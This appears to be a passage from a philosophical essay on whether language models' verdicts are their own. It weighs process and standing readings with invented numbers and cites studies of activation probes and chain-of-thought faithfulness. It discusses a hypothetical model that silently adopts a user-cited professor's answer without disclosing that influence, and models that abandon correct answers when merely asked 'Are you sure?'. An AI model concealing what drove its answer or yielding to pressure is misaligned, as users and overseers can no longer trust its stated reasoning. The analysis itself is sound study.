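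Suppose 1,000 conclusions have received such a warning, and 900 are badly reasoned and 100 soundly reasoned. The agent has an internal signal that its self-assessment can't use, and the signal is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the bad ones. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. If it gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each bad one, it scores 50, whereas dropping everything would score 0. The self-assessment uses a separate check and is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions the agent keeps, and 57 of those 101 are sound. If the agent also dropped those 101, its score would fall to 37.

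The numbers are invented, and Agolli accepts that no study has shown a current system to work this way. Hadas Orgad and colleagues provide the closest evidence. On one set of questions, a probe of a model's activations separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own assessment. But a right answer can come from bad reasoning, and the argument depends on a signal that tracks sound reasoning.

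Agolli's agent is right to keep its conclusion, but it is less clear that the agent holds it for reasons. The agent can't cite or assess the signal, so Burge would probably deny that it is reasoning critically. Agolli sees a case for counting the signal among the agent's grounds if the signal represents whether particular steps of the inference succeeded and the agent already uses it to revise its conclusions. The verdict could then be the agent's own on the standing reading, and the self-assessment would need correcting instead.

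### Three verdicts judged on both readings

Suppose a large model favours B on the greenhouse gas question before it starts to write. On the process reading, the verdict isn't the model's own, because its four paragraphs didn't produce it and the MMLU result gives little reason to suspect hidden deliberation. Ruth could appeal to an earlier occasion when she thought the matter through, but the model probably absorbed this fact while learning to predict text, which is hard to describe as deliberation. On the standing reading, the verdict is the model's own if it would drop B on learning that the question concerned a planet with no water vapour, and would keep B when a user merely asked "Are you sure?" Many models may fail the second condition.

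The process reading is strongest for hard competition problems. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted half of the numbers before the commitment boundary, most of GPT-OSS-20B's answers changed, so the written working had settled them. The standing reading also requires that an answer remain open to revision after the model reaches it. The model sometimes gave up a confident wrong answer, which is encouraging, but it did so before the boundary. Testing the final answer would require pointing out a real mistake after the boundary and seeing whether the model corrected it.

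Suppose a user adds that a professor favours C, and the model answers C without mentioning the professor. If the remark influenced what the model wrote, and that text then led it to C, the verdict passes on the process reading, even though the model reasoned badly. It passes on the standing reading if the model returns to B when someone restores the facts about water vapour that its reasoning left out. In that case the model held C for reasons, though poor ones, much as Roy had poor reasons for his optimism about his daughter's restaurant. If the remark fixed the answer before the model wrote anything, and restoring the facts makes no difference, the verdict fails on both readings.
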